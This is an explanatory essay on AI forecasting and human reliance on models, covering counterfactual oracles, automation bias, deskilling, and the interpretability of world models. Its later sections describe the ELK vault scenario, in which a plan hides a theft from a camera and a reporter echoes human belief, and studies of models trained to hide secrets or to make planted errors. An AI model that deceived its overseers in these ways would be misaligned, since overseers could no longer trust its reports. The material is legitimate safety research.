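
In *Good and safe uses of AI Oracles* (2017), Stuart Armstrong proposed a way to remove the incentive for *oracles*, AI systems that only answer questions. A random mechanism occasionally erases the oracle's answer before anyone sees it, and only these erased answers count towards its score. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) explains that this works because what happens after people read an answer doesn't affect the score, so the oracle gains nothing by influencing them. Its best strategy is always to predict what would happen if nobody read the answer.

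The oracle's answer is sometimes more useful as a warning than as a forecast. On the motorway where congestion is 80 − 0.5f, its answer would be 80, the level if nobody changes route. If drivers see that number, congestion falls to 40, so the forecast is 40 points too high. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) notes that people who ask about future risks want predictions that prove false because someone acted on them. Imperial College's projection of how many people would die without any response was a prediction of this kind.

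The method also requires someone to measure the outcome after an erasure. In Armstrong's example, an oracle predicts whether a medical treatment will work. Its answer is informative only if doctors test the treatment when they haven't seen the answer. They must not ask a second oracle instead, because the first would then be predicting a world that the second had influenced.

Erasures also have to be real, so people sometimes go without a forecast they need. If a city erases one daily flood forecast in a hundred, it gets fewer than four scored forecasts a year, and most of those will fall on dry days. Erasing more would speed up learning but leave the city without a warning more often. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* avoids this problem with a design that erases forecasts only inside the system's own model of the world. The city would then see every forecast, but it would have no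 real cases of unread forecasts to check whether the model is right about what happens when nobody is warned.

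## When people rely on a model too much

A forecast that doesn't change the outcome it predicts can still do harm if people follow it when it is wrong. *Over-reliance* is following a model's output when one's own judgement or other evidence would have worked better. *Under-reliance* is rejecting the output when following it would have worked better. Reliance is *appropriate* when people follow a model when it is the better guide and overrule it otherwise.

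How often people follow a model doesn't show whether they follow it when it is right. Suppose a model answers 100 yes-or-no questions and gets 90 right. One officer overrules only its ten wrong answers and makes no errors. Another overrules ten of its right answers, accepts the ten wrong ones, and makes 20 errors. Both follow the model 90 percent of the time. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), an experiment on persuasive wording, therefore measures the accuracy of people's decisions as well as the share of predictions they follow.

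### How reliance can entrench itself

Suppose a flood-warning model is right in 90 percent of familiar cases but only 50 percent of novel ones, such as storms from an unusual direction. The duty officer is right in 70 percent of both. If n is the share of novel cases, then

model's accuracy = 0.9 × (1 − n) + 0.5 × n = 0.9 − 0.4n

Always deferring to the model is more accurate than the officer's own judgement as long as fewer than half the cases are novel. If years of deferring reduce the officer's accuracy to 55 percent, that threshold rises to 87.5 percent.

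For example, when 60 percent of cases are novel, the officer used to be right 70 percent of the time and the model 66 percent. After losing skill, the officer is right only 55 percent of the time, while the model is still right 66 percent of the time. A manager who compares the current figures will correctly tell the officer to defer to the model, although the warnings are now less accurate than they used to be. In novel cases, their accuracy has fallen from 70 percent to 50 percent.

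If the officer can recognise familiar cases, the best policy is to defer to the model only in those. The table assumes that 20 percent of cases are novel.

| Policy | Accuracy before the loss of skill | Accuracy after it |
|---|---|---|
| Officer decides every case | 70% | 55% |
| Officer always defers | 82% | 82% |
| Officer defers only in familiar cases | 86% | 83% |

An agency that always defers will see no change in its results as the skill disappears. It also has less reason to separate familiar cases from novel ones, because the benefit shrinks from 4 percentage points to 1.

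### Why people stop checking

*Automation bias* is psychologists' term for the tendency to accept an automated system's output instead of looking for other evidence. Accepting output without checking it can be reasonable, however. If a model is right 99 times in 100 and each check takes ten minutes, an officer who checks every output spends an average of almost 17 hours for each error found.

Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, call the extreme case "cognitive surrender", adopting an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny. They contrast it with using a calculator, where a person hands over the arithmetic but stays in control of the problem. Their three experiments used puzzles with a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known puzzle of this kind, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people answer that the ball costs 10 cents,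 but it costs 5 cents.

In the first experiment, 359 people each solved seven puzzles. About a third worked alone, and the rest could consult GPT-4o. The researchers had secretly instructed it to give the right answer to some puzzles, chosen at random, and the tempting wrong answer to the others.

| Condition | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| No AI | 45.8% |
| AI available and right | 71.0% |
| AI available and wrong | 31.5% |

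Participants consulted the AI on just over half the puzzles. When they did, they followed 92.7 percent of its right answers and 79.8 percent of its wrong ones. They were also more confident than people who worked alone (77 percent against 65), although about half the AI's answers were wrong.

The 79.8 percent overstates the AI's influence, because many people would have given the tempting answer anyway. The fall in accuracy from 45.8 to 31.5 percent is a better measure. If the AI affected only the puzzles where people consulted it, accuracy on those puzzles fell by about 27 percentage points.

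Access to the AI still helped on average. If right and wrong advice are given equal weight, participants with the AI solved about 51 percent of the puzzles, compared with 46 percent for those without it. If people trusted every AI equally, even one that was right on only 37 percent of these puzzles would slightly improve the average. An organisation could therefore introduce a model, see its overall results improve and not notice that its staff were accepting most of the model's errors.

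Emergencies make this dependence stronger. In a second experiment, a 30-second limit per puzzle reduced unaided accuracy from 47 to 33 percent. Among people who consulted the AI often, accuracy under the limit was 71 percent when the AI was right and 12 percent when it was wrong.

People who have seen an AI's answer are also less willing to admit that they don't know. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports this effect even when participants were paid for accuracy. The researchers chose questions that the AI would almost always get wrong, so the study did not test the effect of a usually reliable AI. For a duty officer, "I don't know" is often a useful answer because it is a reason to call someone who knows.

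### Anchoring and shared responsibility

*Anchoring* is the tendency to shift an estimate towards a number one has already seen. Suppose a model forecasts that a river will peak at 4 metres. An officer would have estimated 6 metres from the upstream gauges alone, but says 4.5 after seeing the forecast. The average of the two estimates is now 4.25 metres instead of 5, and the estimates seem to confirm each other.

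If the officer writes down an estimate before seeing the forecast, a supervisor can measure the influence:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

The officer first forecast 6, saw the model's forecast of 4, and settled on 4.5. The officer therefore moved (4.5 − 6) / (4 − 6) = 0.75, or three quarters of the way, to the model's forecast. *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026) uses the same sequence in a game where participants act as city managers. They make a forecast, receive advice labelled as coming from a company's AI, a personal AI or a human expert, and then submit a final forecast. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) points out that many people may privately consult the same AI. Their estimates can then agree without being independent.

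Shared responsibility can weaken checking too. Suppose an engineer and an officer each examine every forecast and independently catch 80 percent of the errors, so that only 4 percent get past both. If each assumes that the other is checking and examines only half the forecasts, each catches 40 percent, and 36 percent of the errors get past both, compared with 20 percent for one person who examines every forecast.

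### Supposed predictions and simulated futures

People may even change a decision because they think an AI has predicted it. Naito and Shirado (2026), in *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider*, offered participants two boxes. Box A held $1. Participants were told that Box B held $3 if an AI had predicted they would take only Box B, and nothing if it had predicted they would take both. The contents were already fixed, so taking both boxes always paid $1 more. In the larger of two experiments with this design, 42 to 45 percent gave up the dollar and took only Box B, although no AI had made a prediction. That share was 15 percent when participants were told that a random process had filled Box B.

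The choice comes from a philosophical puzzle called Newcomb's problem, and some philosophers defend taking only Box B. They argue that people who do so are the ones for whom a good predictor will have put in the $3. But if the predictor is right with probability a, this reasoning favours Box B alone only when

3a > 1 + 3(1 − a), or a > 2/3

On average, participants estimated that the AI was about 62 percent accurate, and those who took only Box B gave similar estimates to those who took both boxes. At that accuracy, taking both is the better choice even by the philosophers' argument.

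Experience weakened the effect but did not remove it. In a five-round version where the AI always "predicted" that participants would take both boxes, so Box B was always empty, 31 percent still took only Box B in the last round. Predictions by human experts also produced the effect. In written scenarios about everyday choices such as a job interview, 11 percent gave up the sure gain when there was no prediction, 27 percent when an AI had made one, and 37 percent when a human expert had.

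A simulated story about the future can also influence a choice. In *Simulating Life Paths with Digital Twins*, Poonsiriwong, Yin and colleagues (2025) studied 192 people aged 18 to 28 who faced a real decision, such as whether to apply to law school or medical school. Their system aged each participant's photograph by 30 years, cloned their voice and had a language model speak as the person they might become. Participants who met a future self from only one option shifted towards that option more than a control group who just imagined their futures. When the system proposed a third option, more people chose something they had not been considering.

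These conversations contained no evidence about how either career would turn out, yet they changed what people intended to do. Participants valued the avatars' reasoning about satisfaction and purpose more than their realistic appearance. This suggests that a coherent story may influence people more than a vivid picture, though people can't always tell what influenced them. No group received the same story without the face and voice, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the story from the effect of the face and voice.

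No published experiment appears to have had people make decisions using the rollouts of a learned world model. In *Safety, Security, and Cognitive Risks in World Models*, Parmar (2026) argues that such predictions foster automation bias and misplaced trust, but reports no test on people. The concern is plausible because people can easily take a realistic video of a crowd leaving a building safely as evidence that the exits are wide enough. Yet the most realistic video model in the original Physics-IQ test scored lowest on physics.

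### Reliance in real conversations

Laboratory puzzles don't show how often people hand over decisions that matter to them. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used an automated tool to rate 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude on whether they could distort a user's beliefs, replace the user's value judgements or lead to actions that conflict with the user's values. Two of the four authors worked at Anthropic.

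Severe cases were rare. The most common type, a severe risk of distorted beliefs, occurred in fewer than one in 1,000 conversations. But at a rate of one in 2,000, a service with ten million conversations a day would still have 5,000 cases daily.

In one pattern, users repeatedly asked what to write to a romantic partner. The assistant supplied word-for-word messages, told users how many hours to wait before replying, and estimated probabilities. It in effect served as both a social world model and a planner, and the user carried out the plan. Some users later regretted sending messages the AI had written and felt the words weren't their own.

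Users also gave conversations with moderate or severe risk more approval than average, so a developer who trains an assistant on approval may reward the behaviour. The share of such conversations in user feedback rose between late 2024 and late 2025, but the kinds of people who send feedback may also have changed. Sharma and colleagues mostly measured the potential for harm, and their data can't show what users would have done without the assistant.

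### Loss of skill

Sharma and colleagues don't treat every lost skill as harmful. Someone who has forgotten how to navigate by the stars can still reach their destination with GPS. The loss matters when people need the skill to notice that a model is wrong or to manage without the model.

The best-known evidence of such a loss of skill comes from colonoscopy, in which doctors search the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres. In late 2021 the centres introduced an AI that marks suspicious spots on the screen, and used it on some days but not others. The doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4 percent of examinations in the three months before the AI was introduced, and in 22.4 percent of those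 they did without it in the three months after. This is a fall of 6 percentage points, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.6 to 10.5.

The study compared two periods, so changes in patients or season could explain part of the fall. Venet Osmani of Queen Mary University of London, quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), cautioned against concluding that AI alone was responsible. The number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, barely changed.

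In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 examinations before, during and after a period with AI. The table shows how often they found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
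| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither group's results after the AI period differed significantly from its results before. But the data are compatible with a fall among the experienced doctors from 28 to about 23 percent, so the trial doesn't rule out a moderate loss. The Polish doctors kept switching between days with and without AI, while the Norwegians stopped using it. The Polish doctors may have kept a habit of leaving the search to the AI that the Norwegians gradually lost, though neither study tested this.

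Other evidence is limited. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, found only one study with direct evidence of lost skill, the Polish one. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) report in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* that learning with AI improved trainees' later work, but they evaluated only six doctors.

People can also fail to learn a skill in the first place. According to *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026), generative AI reduced both the time students spent on maths problems and how much they learned from them. The paper contrasts this with calculators and search engines, which saved time without the same decline in learning because students still did the reasoning. Students who skip the reasoning will be unable to rely on their own judgement when a model is wrong.

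### When people ignore a better model

Relying on a model too little is also common. In 2015 Dietvorst and colleagues showed that people often abandon an algorithm after seeing it make an error, even if it is more accurate than they are. The researchers called this *algorithm aversion*. In 2019 Logg and colleagues found that in other tasks people prefer an algorithm's advice to a person's.

Rejecting a model's advice can also lead to worse decisions. Hoffman, Kahn and Li studied 15 companies that introduced a test for job applicants, and reported in 2018 that managers who hired against its recommendations ended up with worse employees on average. In a 2023 study of bail decisions, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang estimated that 90 percent of judges did worse than the algorithm when they overruled it. The other 10 percent did better, so a ban on overruling would have made those judges' decisions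 worse.

In medicine, refusing to use AI may lead to deaths. Budzyń and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 20 randomised trials in which AI raised the share of patients with a detected adenoma by 8.1 percentage points. At that rate, a clinic that refused to use AI would find adenomas in about 81 fewer of every 1,000 patients examined. The number of deaths this would cause is unknown. *Human-machine collaboration in colorectal cancer screening* notes that nobody has yet shown that finding more very small growths reduces cancer deaths, and that doctors using AI also removed 39 percent more polyps of a usually harmless type.

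Two meta-analyses compare the performance of people working with AI to that of people alone and AI alone. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 106 experiments, mostly with older kinds of AI. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) repeated the comparison for generative AI using 420 papers. The figures are differences in performance, in standard deviations.

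| Comparison | 2024 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| People with AI, against people alone | +0.64 | +0.53 |
| People with AI, against the better of the two alone | −0.23 | −0.35 |

These results are consistent with each other. Suppose a model is right 90 percent of the time and a person 70 percent, and the person follows the model in a random half of cases. Together they are right 80 percent of the time, which is better than the person alone but worse than the model alone, so the person should have followed the model more often.

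The 2024 analysis found gains from combining people and AI when the people were better than the AI, and losses when the AI was better. These losses suggest that people relied on the AI too little, but an average can also hide cases where they relied on it too much, as in the puzzle experiments. The 2026 figures call for some caution because only 171 of the 1,955 measured effects included a test of the AI alone, results varied widely between experiments, and AI agents selected the papers and extracted the data, with small checks by the researchers.

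### What the remedies achieve

In 2021 Buçinca and colleagues tested ways of making people think before they accept an AI's suggestion. Some of their 199 participants had to decide before seeing it, some had to wait for it, and some saw it only if they asked. Participants accepted fewer wrong suggestions with these designs than when they were shown a suggestion and an explanation. The benefit was larger for people who enjoy demanding thought. Participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced over-reliance most, so a company that selects features by customer satisfaction will tend to remove those designs.

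Deciding first can also make people rely on the model too little instead of too much, because someone who has committed to an answer may defend it against a better one. For the river forecast, the agency could avoid this by averaging the officer's first estimate with the model's, without asking the officer to revise it.

Some experimental evidence suggests that showing uncertainty can also reduce overreliance. In 2024 Kim and colleagues gave 404 people medical questions with AI answers, some of which began with phrases such as "I'm not sure, but". Participants who saw these phrases agreed with the AI less often and were more accurate, although they still accepted some wrong answers.

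Such warnings help only if they appear in the right cases and the user can do better than the model in those cases. Suppose 20 percent of cases are novel, and the flood model flags half of them for the officer to decide. Overall accuracy rises from 82 to 84 percent if the officer still has the original skill, but only to 82.5 percent if that skill has declined.

The evidence on whether AI explanations help people is mixed. Vaccaro and colleagues found in 2026 that AI improved people's performance more in experiments where it explained its answers. But in a 2021 experiment, Bansal and colleagues found that explanations made people more likely to accept an AI's recommendation whether it was right or wrong. Both findings can be true if the AI is usually right, because accepting more of its answers then raises average accuracy.

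In their third experiment, Shaw and Nave tested payment and feedback together. Some participants earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer and learned immediately whether they were right. They rejected 42 percent of the AI's wrong answers, compared with 20 percent in the control group, and followed 92 percent of its right ones, compared with 88 percent. They still accepted more than half of the wrong answers. People often get no such feedback on real decisions. After an evacuation, for example, nobody may learn whether staying would have been safe.

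People can also divide the work with the model instead of reviewing everything it does. Vaccaro and colleagues found better results in the 2026 experiments where people and AI handled different parts of a task. Those experiments may have differed from the others in other ways, so the division of work may not explain the better results. Dividing work into familiar and novel cases also requires someone who can tell them apart.

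Regular practice without the model is the most direct protection against a loss of skill, but it can lower overall accuracy. Suppose the flood officer handles a random 10 percent of cases alone, and this is enough to keep the officer's unaided accuracy at its original 70 percent. If the officer can recognise novel cases, overall accuracy is 0.9 × 86 + 0.1 × 70 = 84.4 percent, better than the 83 percent without practice. If the officer can't recognise them and defers to the model on all the other cases, practice lowers accuracy from 82 to 80.8 percent, and its only benefit is that someone competent is available when the model fails.

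The Polish doctors regularly worked without AI on the days when it was off, and their detection rate still fell, so a little practice may not be enough. The flood officer could also practise on recorded storms, which would put nobody at risk and provide immediate feedback. None of these studies tested whether that kind of practice preserves skill.

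## What decision-makers cannot check

A duty officer who doubts a flood warning needs to find out why the model issued it. *Opacity* is the inability of a model's users, or the people it affects, to find out why it makes its predictions. It has three causes: people can't interpret the calculations inside a large network, owners keep details of their models secret, and nobody observes the results of actions that weren't taken.

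Publishing a model's *weights*, the numbers it learned in training, helps only with secrecy. To end that secrecy, the owner also has to disclose the training data and say which version is in use.

| What people can't see | Example | What publishing the weights achieves |
|---|---|---|
| The meaning of internal states | Which numbers, if any, represent the strength of a levee | Specialists can investigate, but may not find an answer |
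| Details the owner keeps secret | Whether the model changed last week | Outsiders can examine and test a fixed version |
| Results of options not taken | Whether the town would have flooded without barriers | Nothing |

Suppose a river agency has put up barriers before every storm for ten years, and one storm in ten still caused a flood. One model predicts a flood risk of 10 percent with barriers and 40 percent without them. Another predicts 10 and 12 percent. The records support both models equally, but only the 40 percent figure makes the barriers look worthwhile. Anyone with the weights can calculate what each model predicts for an unprotected town, but they can't determine which prediction is right.

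A randomised trial can measure a treatment's average effect, but not its effect on each patient. Suppose 70 percent of treated patients survive and 50 percent of untreated patients do. The treatment may save 20 patients in every 100 and harm none, or it may save 50 and kill 30. The trial can't distinguish these cases, because no patient is in both groups. So nobody can directly check a model's prediction of how much a treatment will help a particular patient.

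### The street map inside a taxi model

Internal states are hard to judge even for researchers with complete access and the right answer. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained language-model-style networks on routes through Manhattan, represented as 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. Each training example gave a start, a destination and a list of turns such as "north" or "southwest", but no map. They trained one network on shortest routes, one on shortest routes varied to imitate traffic, and one on random wandering.

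All three predicted a legal next turn almost every time. Vafa and colleagues show why this is weak evidence with a variant of Connect-4 in which players drop discs into seven columns until the board is full. On a board 1,000 rows high, a program that picks columns at random, with no information about the board, makes a legal move in more than 99 percent of positions.

They therefore used tests that cover longer sequences of turns. If two routes end at the same intersection and have the same destination, the same continuations are possible from there, and a network with a coherent map should accept the same ones after both routes. If two routes end at different intersections, the network should accept a continuation that is possible from only one of them after that route and reject it after the other. A third test forced detours by sometimes replacing the network's chosen turn with the legal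 turn it ranked lowest.

| Training routes | Treated routes to the same place alike | Found the differences between places | Valid routes with 10% detours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 10% | 20% | 6% |
| Shortest, with variation | 5% | 24% | 4% |
| Random | 50% | 100% | 100% |

Without detours, 97 percent of the first network's routes were the shortest possible. Someone who judged the networks by ordinary trips would therefore have chosen one of the worst performers on these tests. The network trained on random routes did much better, but it completed only 51 percent of its trips when detours replaced 75 percent of its turns.

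Vafa and colleagues also reconstructed the map that this network's routes implied. The map contained streets with impossible directions and streets that would have to fly over others. When they added random errors to correct routes at the network's error rate, the reconstructed map stayed much closer to the real one. They concluded that the network was "very far from recovering the true street map".

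Two years later, in *World Modeling in Transformers*, Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026) examined the internal activity of the network trained on random routes and came to a different conclusion. They could identify the taxi's current intersection from this activity with at least 90 percent accuracy for 99.6 percent of intersections. To test whether the network used this information, they changed the position it represented internally to a different intersection, one turn from the destination. For 94 percent of the intersections they could test, the network then chose the correct turn from the new position in more than half of the trials. They could also predict, in 89 percent of cases, which intersection a turn would lead to.

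Beckmann and colleagues attribute the errors to the network losing track of its position. The network stores thousands of intersections in a small space, so their representations overlap. On long trips far from the destination, which were rare in training, the signal for the true position weakens and a wrong intersection can become more active. The network then makes a turn that is legal at the wrong intersection but not at the true one. When the researchers strengthened the correct signal, success in the detour test rose from 63 to 72 percent. This supports their explanation, but the network still failed more than a quarter of the time.

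*Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) had already limited the original test to trips within the range of lengths seen in training, because a failure on longer trips might reflect poor long-range planning rather than a bad map.

The reply shows that bad routes don't prove a network has a bad map. But by Beckmann and colleagues' own measure, the two networks trained on efficient routes reliably represented only 13 and 17 percent of intersections. Vafa and colleagues' broader warning also still holds, because a network can find shortest routes almost perfectly with a poor map. The reason for a bad route makes no difference to the passenger, but it matters to a developer, because a network that loses track of its position needs practice on long trips, while one with a wrong map needs better information about the streets.

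Large language models also solved problems but failed the tests of coherence. Vafa and colleagues gave GPT-4 puzzles about the seating order of three people, and it solved every one that had complete information. But when two sets of clues left the same arrangements possible, it usually gave inconsistent answers about which further clues were allowed, scoring 0.21 out of 1.

### Planets without gravity

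A follow-up study used planets, where the correct theory is even better known. Johannes Kepler described orbits as ellipses, which was enough to predict them. Isaac Newton later explained them by a force, which also applies to falling apples and tides:

F ∝ m₁m₂ / r²

The gravitational force between two bodies is proportional to the product of their masses and falls with the square of the distance between them. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) trained a network on 10 million simulated sequences of planetary positions. The network predicted the planets' next positions with an R² above 0.9999, where 1 is perfect.

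To test whether the network had learned anything like Newton's theory, the researchers trained it further on a few examples of a new task and observed how it generalised. People who know Newton's law need few examples to work out forces, because the law rules out most wrong answers. The network predicted the force on each planet poorly. The researchers then searched for the formula that best described its predictions in each of five samples of solar systems, and found five different formulas, none of them Newton's. One was F ∝ cos(cos(2.19m₁)), which leaves out distance. A comparison model with access to the true masses, positions and velocities produced the correct law every time.

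*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) traced part of the failure to how the network received its data. The original study had divided each coordinate into 7,000 intervals and given each interval an unrelated starting representation, so the network had to learn that neighbouring intervals were close together. It learned this only roughly, and without accurate distances it couldn't calculate a force that depends on them.

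Liu and colleagues gave a network the coordinates as ordinary numbers and added noise during training to make it more stable. They then varied how many past positions the network received, and tested whether a simple formula could recover either the force or the shape of the ellipse from its internal activity.

| Past positions available | R² for the force | R² for the ellipse |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | about 0.9 | 0.998 |
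| 2 | 0.999 | about 0.9 |

The network fitted an ellipse, as Kepler had, when it was given a long record of positions, but had to rely on something like Newton's force when it was given only two. The ellipse-fitting network made better predictions because a long record averages out noise, so an agency that selected on accuracy would have chosen the network that represented the force less well.

That could work for predicting the path of an undisturbed planet but not for steering a spacecraft, because once the engine fires, most of the recorded positions belong to an orbit the spacecraft has left. Liu and colleagues only speculate that a network with the right mechanism would cope better with such changes. Their orbits were also simpler than the original ones and always had the same gravitational strength, so the result doesn't show that a network can learn how force depends on mass. They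 showed that the force can be read from the network, but they didn't edit it to see whether the predictions change. Beckmann and colleagues did run that test, with positions.

### Getting a model to report what it represents

Researchers could check the taxi and planet models because they had a street map and Newton's law. For harder problems, people would like to ask the model itself. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) uses the example of a vault that protects a diamond to explain why the model's answers might be misleading.

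An AI controls the doors, locks and other devices of a vault that holds a diamond. A predictor uses pictures from the vault's camera to predict what the camera would show after a possible sequence of actions. A planner searches through many sequences, and people judge the predicted videos. Some sequences are too complicated for anyone to follow. In one of these, a thief takes the diamond and puts a picture of it in front of the camera. The predicted video looks perfect, so people approve the plan.

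To predict that video, the predictor must in some way represent the tampering. The developers could add a *reporter*, a component that uses the predictor's internal state to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still in the vault?" They would train it on simple cases where people are sure of the answer, and hope it also answers correctly in complicated ones.

Two very different reporters would do equally well in that training:

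- a *direct translator* converts the predictor's internal state into human terms and gives the answer that follows from it;
- a *human simulator* works out what a person would believe after seeing the video, and gives that answer.

The direct translator and the human simulator give the same answers in simple cases. In the case of the hidden theft, the direct translator's answer is "no" and the human simulator's is "yes". Human labelling mistakes favour the human simulator. If people mislabel 50 of 10,000 training examples, training penalises a perfect direct translator 50 times but never penalises a perfect human simulator.

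More cameras would make tampering harder, but Christiano and colleagues didn't want safety to depend on continually improving sensors to keep up with the AI's plans. They looked for a training method that works even in the worst case, and tested each proposal by trying to invent a situation in which it fails. They considered more varied training data and penalties meant to favour honest reporters, and concluded that the versions they examined were insufficient. In December 2021 they hoped for significant progress within a year.

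*ELK prize results*, from a contest run by the Alignment Research Center, describes a family of proposals that reward reporters whose answers depend on what is really happening. In the Center's vault example, the camera might show the same picture whether the diamond is safe or stolen. A human simulator would then have to give the same answer in both cases, while a direct translator could give different ones. Sensitivity isn't enough by itself, because a reporter could also vary its answers with some hidden detail that has nothing to do with the diamond.

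Other researchers skip the trained reporter and look for truth in the network's activity. *Attention Gathers, MLPs Compose* (2026) summarises several experiments. In 2023 Mallen and colleagues trained language models to make systematic errors whenever the name "Bob" appeared, and found that the middle layers often still represented the right answer. Cywiński and colleagues (2025) trained models to use a secret while denying that they had it, which lets researchers test methods for extracting secrets. These results are encouraging, but the researchers knew what to look for because they had planted the error or the secret, and nobody would know what to look for in a plan that no person understands.

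*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (August 2026) proposes training a language model with evaluators of varying quality and telling it how good each one is. Developers would then ask the model for the answer that an ideal evaluator would approve. This depends on the model extrapolating correctly from the evaluators used in training to one that doesn't exist, which is close to the original difficulty. As of 2026 there are useful partial methods, but no general solution to the vault problem.

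### Whether joint-embedding models can be audited

The vault's predictor at least produces a video, but a joint-embedding model such as V-JEPA 2 predicts only a list of numbers. Tran calls these models "inherently opaque" because nothing in the design makes their representations readable. When such a system fails, people can examine the consequence but have no picture of what the system predicted. Two technical papers support the narrower point about output. *Probing the Latent World* (2026) describes the interpretability problem as a structural result of leaving out the part that draws pictures, and *From Generation to Simulation* (2026) says that conventional software can't interpret the numbers either.

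The medical AI company Nabla claims nearly the opposite. It has partnered with AMI Labs, Yann LeCun's company for non-generative world models, and hopes to use these models to predict how a patient's condition will develop. Tran reports that Nabla expects the systems to work from an explicit, traceable internal state, which would leave an audit trail and help regulators approve more autonomous tools. Nabla has a commercial interest in this argument, and Tran describes the medical applications as a long-term aspiration.

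The claims conflict less than they seem to, because people can record a state without understanding it. A hospital could save every number behind a prediction and still not know what any of them means.

Mathematical results show when the numbers might have a clear meaning. *When Does LeJEPA Learn a World Model?* (2026) considers a world made of independent, normally distributed variables and finds that a joint-embedding model can recover them "up to rotation". Suppose the variables are a patient's heart rate h and blood pressure b, in standard deviations from the average. The model's two numbers might then be

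u = (h + b) / √2 and v = (h − b) / √2

A patient with a fast heart rate and low blood pressure (h = 2, b = −2), which can be a sign of shock, has u = 0 and v ≈ 2.8. Together, u and v contain the same information as h and b, but neither is the heart rate or the blood pressure. A researcher with measurements from enough patients could undo the rotation.

*I Act Therefore I Am* (2026) warns that accurate prediction doesn't generally mean that a model has recovered the true causes. The paper proves that, under certain assumptions about how actions affect the system, a modified model can recover each cause separately, although in an unknown order and on an unknown scale. Such a model would be much easier to audit, but real patients may not satisfy the assumptions because, for example, heart rate and blood pressure aren't independent.

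An experiment could test whether a particular product's audit trail helps auditors find and explain the model's failures. One group of auditors would receive the inputs, predictions and recorded internal states for a set of patients, including some for whom the model had failed. A second group would receive the same material without the internal states. Both groups would try to identify the failures and their causes before learning the outcomes. The first group would then name the part of the state that represents blood pressure, and the developers would change that part to see whether the prediction changed as it should. If the first group did no better than the second, the audit trail would record the model's states without helping auditors explain its failures.

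A generative model should have to pass the same test. Its pictures are easier to look at, but the vault's video also looked fine.

### Scientist AI

Some researchers want to design models that people can check from the start. In 2025 the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and colleagues proposed *Scientist AI*, a system that explains and predicts but pursues no goals of its own. Worden describes its two parts. A world model proposes theories that could explain the evidence and gives each a probability. An inference machine then uses all of them to answer questions, such as how likely an action is to cause harm:

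P(harm | action, evidence) = Σ P(theory | evidence) × P(harm | action, theory)

Suppose an AI that operates a dam is about to open the main valve. Based on the evidence, there is a 90 percent chance that the valve is sound, in which case opening it has a 0.1 percent chance of causing a flood, and a 10 percent chance that it is cracked, in which case the chance of a flood is 30 percent. The total risk is 0.9 × 0.1% + 0.1 × 30%, or about 3.1 percent. A system that relied only on the most probable theory, that the valve is sound, would report 0.1 percent. If the limit is 1 percent, Scientist AI would block the action, and an engineer could see that the decision depends on whether the valve is cracked and send someone to inspect it.

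*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026) develops a design with similar aims and applies it to the vault problem. The system has to state, in ordinary language, the hidden facts it relies on and their probabilities. It treats "The diamond is in the vault" and "A guard reports that the diamond is in the vault" as different statements, so users can ask about the fact itself rather than what a person would report. Training penalises explanations that don't support their conclusions. In the dam example, a system that gave the probabilities above but put the risk at 0.5 percent would be inconsistent.

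However, consistency doesn't guarantee truth. If the system gives the crack a probability of 0.1 percent, that figure can be far too low even though the calculation is perfectly consistent. The system also can't put everything it represents into words. The paper acknowledges that it hasn't fully solved the problem of eliciting latent knowledge, but argues that its safety guarantees don't need a full solution.

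In June 2025 Bengio launched LawZero, a non-profit, with about $30 million to develop Scientist AI. No computer can add up every possible theory about a complicated situation, so Scientist AI has to use a neural network to approximate the sum. This brings back part of the opacity the design was meant to remove.

Worden argues that a safety case cannot rest on a neural network alone. He compares such a network to a multiplication program that looks up answers in a huge table of unknown origin. If the program gets 120 test questions right, he says, people know only that it works for those 120. He wants engineers to build the controlling world model from conventional software, whose properties they can prove.

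This goes too far in two ways. If the 120 questions are a random sample of those the program will face, the error rate is below about 2.5 percent with 95 percent confidence. An error rate of 2.5 percent would still be far too high for a dam, and the bound no longer applies if conditions change or an attacker chooses the questions, so Worden's conclusion holds for many safety-critical uses. He also says that nobody can construct a manageable theory of a large network, but in a network with about 1.5 billion weights, Beckmann and colleagues traced 93.5 percent of the illegal turns in one of their tests to four kinds of internal failure. This is only a partial theory of a network that does one simple task, but it explains more than a list of weights does.

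### Models with a verifier

In 2024 David Dalrymple and colleagues proposed a stricter approach called *guaranteed safe AI*, which has three parts. A world model describes how actions affect the environment, in a form that experts can audit. A safety specification states which outcomes are unacceptable. A verifier checks a proof that the AI's plan will avoid those outcomes or keep their probability below a stated limit.

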